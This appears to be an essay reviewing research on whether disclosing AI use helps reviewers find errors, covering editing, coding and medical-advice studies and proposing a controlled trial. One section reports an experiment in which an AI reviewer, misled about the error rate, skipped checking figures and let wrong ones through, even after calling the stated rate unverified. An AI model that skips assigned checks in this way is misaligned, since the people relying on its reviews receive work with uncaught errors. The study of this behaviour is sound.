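When the source was hidden, participants changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI abstracts, which they also found more readable. (Participants with doctorates edited the AI text more.) When they knew the source, the gap shrank to 37 characters, which could be due to chance.

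The measured gap shrank because people edited human text less once they knew a person had written it, perhaps out of deference to the author. They also edited AI text less, though that drop could be due to chance. The paper's conclusion that AI abstracts received more editing after disclosure contradicts its own averages, which show less. The true gap may not have shrunk, since a rough calculation from the published averages puts the change anywhere from about 50 characters wider to about 105 characters narrower.

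The peer reviewers' decisions did not depend significantly on the source. The largest difference was among AI abstracts, which they accepted more often when the editor had known about the AI, but this could be chance (p = 0.08). These results can't show how reviewers respond to disclosure, because the reviewers never received any. The ICML trial, which found no effect on acceptance, doesn't show this either, because it varied whether reviewers were allowed to use AI themselves.

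The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how many errors an editor catches. An editor can rewrite a whole clumsy sentence without correcting an error, or prevent a serious misunderstanding by changing "12%" to "21%". A light edit may mean that the editor trusted the text too much or that the text needed little work. Hazra and colleagues didn't count factual errors in the abstracts before and after editing, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. The trial shows that knowing the source can change how much people edit, at least in human-written text.

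### A machine that knew the error rate

In theory, reviewers should benefit from knowing about AI use because they can match their checking to the risk. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should check if each further minute is less likely than the last to reveal an error. The best checking time is

V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R).

Here q is the chance that a draft contains an error, κ is the average time needed to find an error if there is one, c is the cost of missing it and R is the cost of fixing it. Checking isn't worthwhile when q is below a threshold, q†. If κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and R is 10, q† is about 0.85%, and the reviewer should spend about 4 minutes on a draft with a 2% chance of error and 12 minutes on one with a 10% chance.

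Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, would behave this way. It reviewed short financial briefs containing nine figures, some with one deliberately wrong, and could look up each figure in company filings. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error (27/600 minutes).

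In 120 reviews, Lijo told the model the true error rate. The model checked more figures as the rate rose, but in 96% of the reviews it checked either none or all of them. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of them, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. Checking therefore followed expected cost, but it rose in one jump, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase.

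The model's reviews were much worse when it was given false information about the error rate. Lijo gave the model 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. It looked up an average of 7.2 fewer figures per draft than when it was told the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none. In the prompt's units, the model saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that instruction, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

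This experiment tested one machine that had the costs written into its prompt. It provides no direct evidence about people, and its relevance to disclosure is mainly theoretical. "AI used" doesn't include an error rate, so the reviewer has to guess one, and in Lijo's formula guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high. With the costs above, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they really are wastes up to 33.5 minutes per draft, while one who believes they are ten times more common wastes about 7.

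### Experiments that counted errors

The most direct evidence that knowing helps people comes from a small study of programmers. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people at a university, most of them students, to validate and repair code that Copilot had written. The code contained 12 bugs, such as giving lions feathers in a program for managing a zoo. The researchers told half the participants that the code came from Copilot and told the other half nothing about its source.

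The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, or about 6.9 per person, while the uninformed group fixed 44.6%, or about 5.4 per person. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. The informed participants also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload. Of the 14 uninformed participants, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI had written the code.

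This supports the case for disclosure only weakly. With 14 people in each group, a few good programmers could account for much of the difference. Participants knew they were repairing code, whereas a reviewer may not expect to find anything wrong. They could also use Copilot, and the informed group used it more, so that group may have been better at fixing bugs without being better at noticing them. Today's models also make fewer mistakes as obvious as giving a lion feathers.

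A much larger medical experiment found no benefit. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the physicians read that it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. The 138 radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label did not significantly change how often they or the other 127 physicians reached the right diagnosis. Wrong advice misled physicians under both labels. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians made the wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong.

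Each physician saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect of the label. The task also differed from ordinary review, because the physicians made their own diagnoses rather than checking a colleague's finished report. But the study shows why ratings are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, since the radiologists rated the AI's advice lower and followed it anyway.

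Other medical studies look at how people use advice that they know or believe comes from an AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, with final samples of 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants classified pictures of tissue by the colour of most of the cells, and an AI sometimes gave them wrong suggestions. In the first experiment, people followed fewer of the wrong suggestions when told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning also helped. But in the third experiment, people with both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who worked alone.

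The wording of a disclosure may matter as much as its presence. Telling reviewers what the AI tends to get wrong could help them check its work more than naming the model would.

### How a label could backfire

An AI label could make some reviewers trust the work too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment had no group that believed the suggestions came from a person, so it can't show that the AI label made the suggestions more persuasive.

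In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up to Gaube's study, physicians who were not radiologists diagnosed more accurately when the label attributed the advice to an AI. All the advice was correct, so following it more readily helped, but following wrong advice as readily would do harm. In Khojah's experiment, a test manager who expected AI to make fewer logical errors than people said he paid little attention to code labelled as AI-generated unless he had time to spare, but his eye movements showed that he spent longer on it.

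Other reviewers may become suspicious of everything labelled as AI-generated. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports earlier research in which AI labels reduced trust in headlines even when the headlines were true, although another study found no significant effect. Hazra and colleagues cite marking experiments by Fiedler and Döpke that used excerpts from German theses. Evaluators preferred text labelled as human-written to identical text labelled as AI-generated, even when the labels were false.

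Suspicion can lead a reviewer to find more errors without making her any better at telling good work from bad. Suppose she reads 100 faulty passages and 100 sound ones. Without a label disclosing AI use, she objects to 50 of the faulty passages and 10 of the sound ones. With the label, she objects to 65 of the faulty passages and 35 of the sound ones. She catches 15 more errors, but the share of her objections that are correct falls from 83% to 65%, and authors have to answer 25 more mistaken objections.

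Labels may also stop working when every item has one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read identical human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles. If reviewers also take extra care only when they believe they are seeing a mixture, labelling every item would remove that extra care. This is a guess, because the experiment measured trust, not care, and nobody in it read hundreds of labels over several months.

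If only some items have labels, people may become less careful with the rest. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* also describes research on online warnings in which items without a warning seemed more credible when others had one. This "implied truth effect" persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy. The risk is greatest where few people comply with a disclosure rule, because much of the unlabelled work then contains AI text too. If labels help reviewers find ten more errors in labelled work but make them miss ten more elsewhere, reviewers catch no more errors overall.

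### The missing trial

Nobody appears to have run a large experiment in which professional reviewers check AI-assisted work containing known errors and only some of them know about the AI. Tang and colleagues came closest, but tested only 28 people, mostly students. The Microsoft study by Butler and colleagues was large, and some of its code contained planted bugs. It found that the AI label did not change the number of comments, but did not report how many of the bugs those comments identified. Counting the bugs identified in the existing comments would be an easy first step.

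A proper trial could use existing materials. Litvak has published ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors, which only AI systems have reviewed so far. Two other tests show that people can do this kind of task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 radiology reports, and less senior doctors found 80.0%. Fan and Chang (2026), in *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, had 639 students look for 12 errors planted in an AI-written report, and gave credit only for explaining what was wrong, not for marking the right passage by luck. Neither test varied what people knew about the source.

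The trial would give each reviewer a mixed batch of human and AI-assisted papers and a fixed amount of time. It would randomly assign reviewers to one of four versions:

- no information about AI use
- "AI used" on the AI-assisted papers
- a statement of what the AI did and how the authors checked it
- "AI used" on every paper, with AI use limited to polishing in the human-led ones

These labels could all be true, so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone. The AI-assisted papers should contain errors typical of AI, such as invented references, and the human-led papers should contain errors typical of people. Otherwise the trial wouldn't measure the main advantage of knowing the source, which is that reviewers know what kind of error to look for.

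The main result would be the number of planted errors that reviewers correctly explain. Counting these across the whole batch would reveal any loss of care with unlabelled papers. The researchers should also count mistaken objections and record ratings and time spent. At the end, they should ask each reviewer what the label said, a check that the Microsoft study lacked.

Such a trial would need only about 300 reviewers, 75 for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors found. This assumes that each reviewer's batch contains ten errors and that results from the same person are mildly correlated (0.1). Testing for fatigue would require a longer trial, since reviewers may read the first label carefully and ignore the fiftieth.

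A conference could also run a less controlled test during its normal peer review by showing the AI statement to a random half of each paper's reviewers. It couldn't plant errors in real submissions, but area chairs who didn't know which reviewers had seen the statement could judge which reported errors were genuine.
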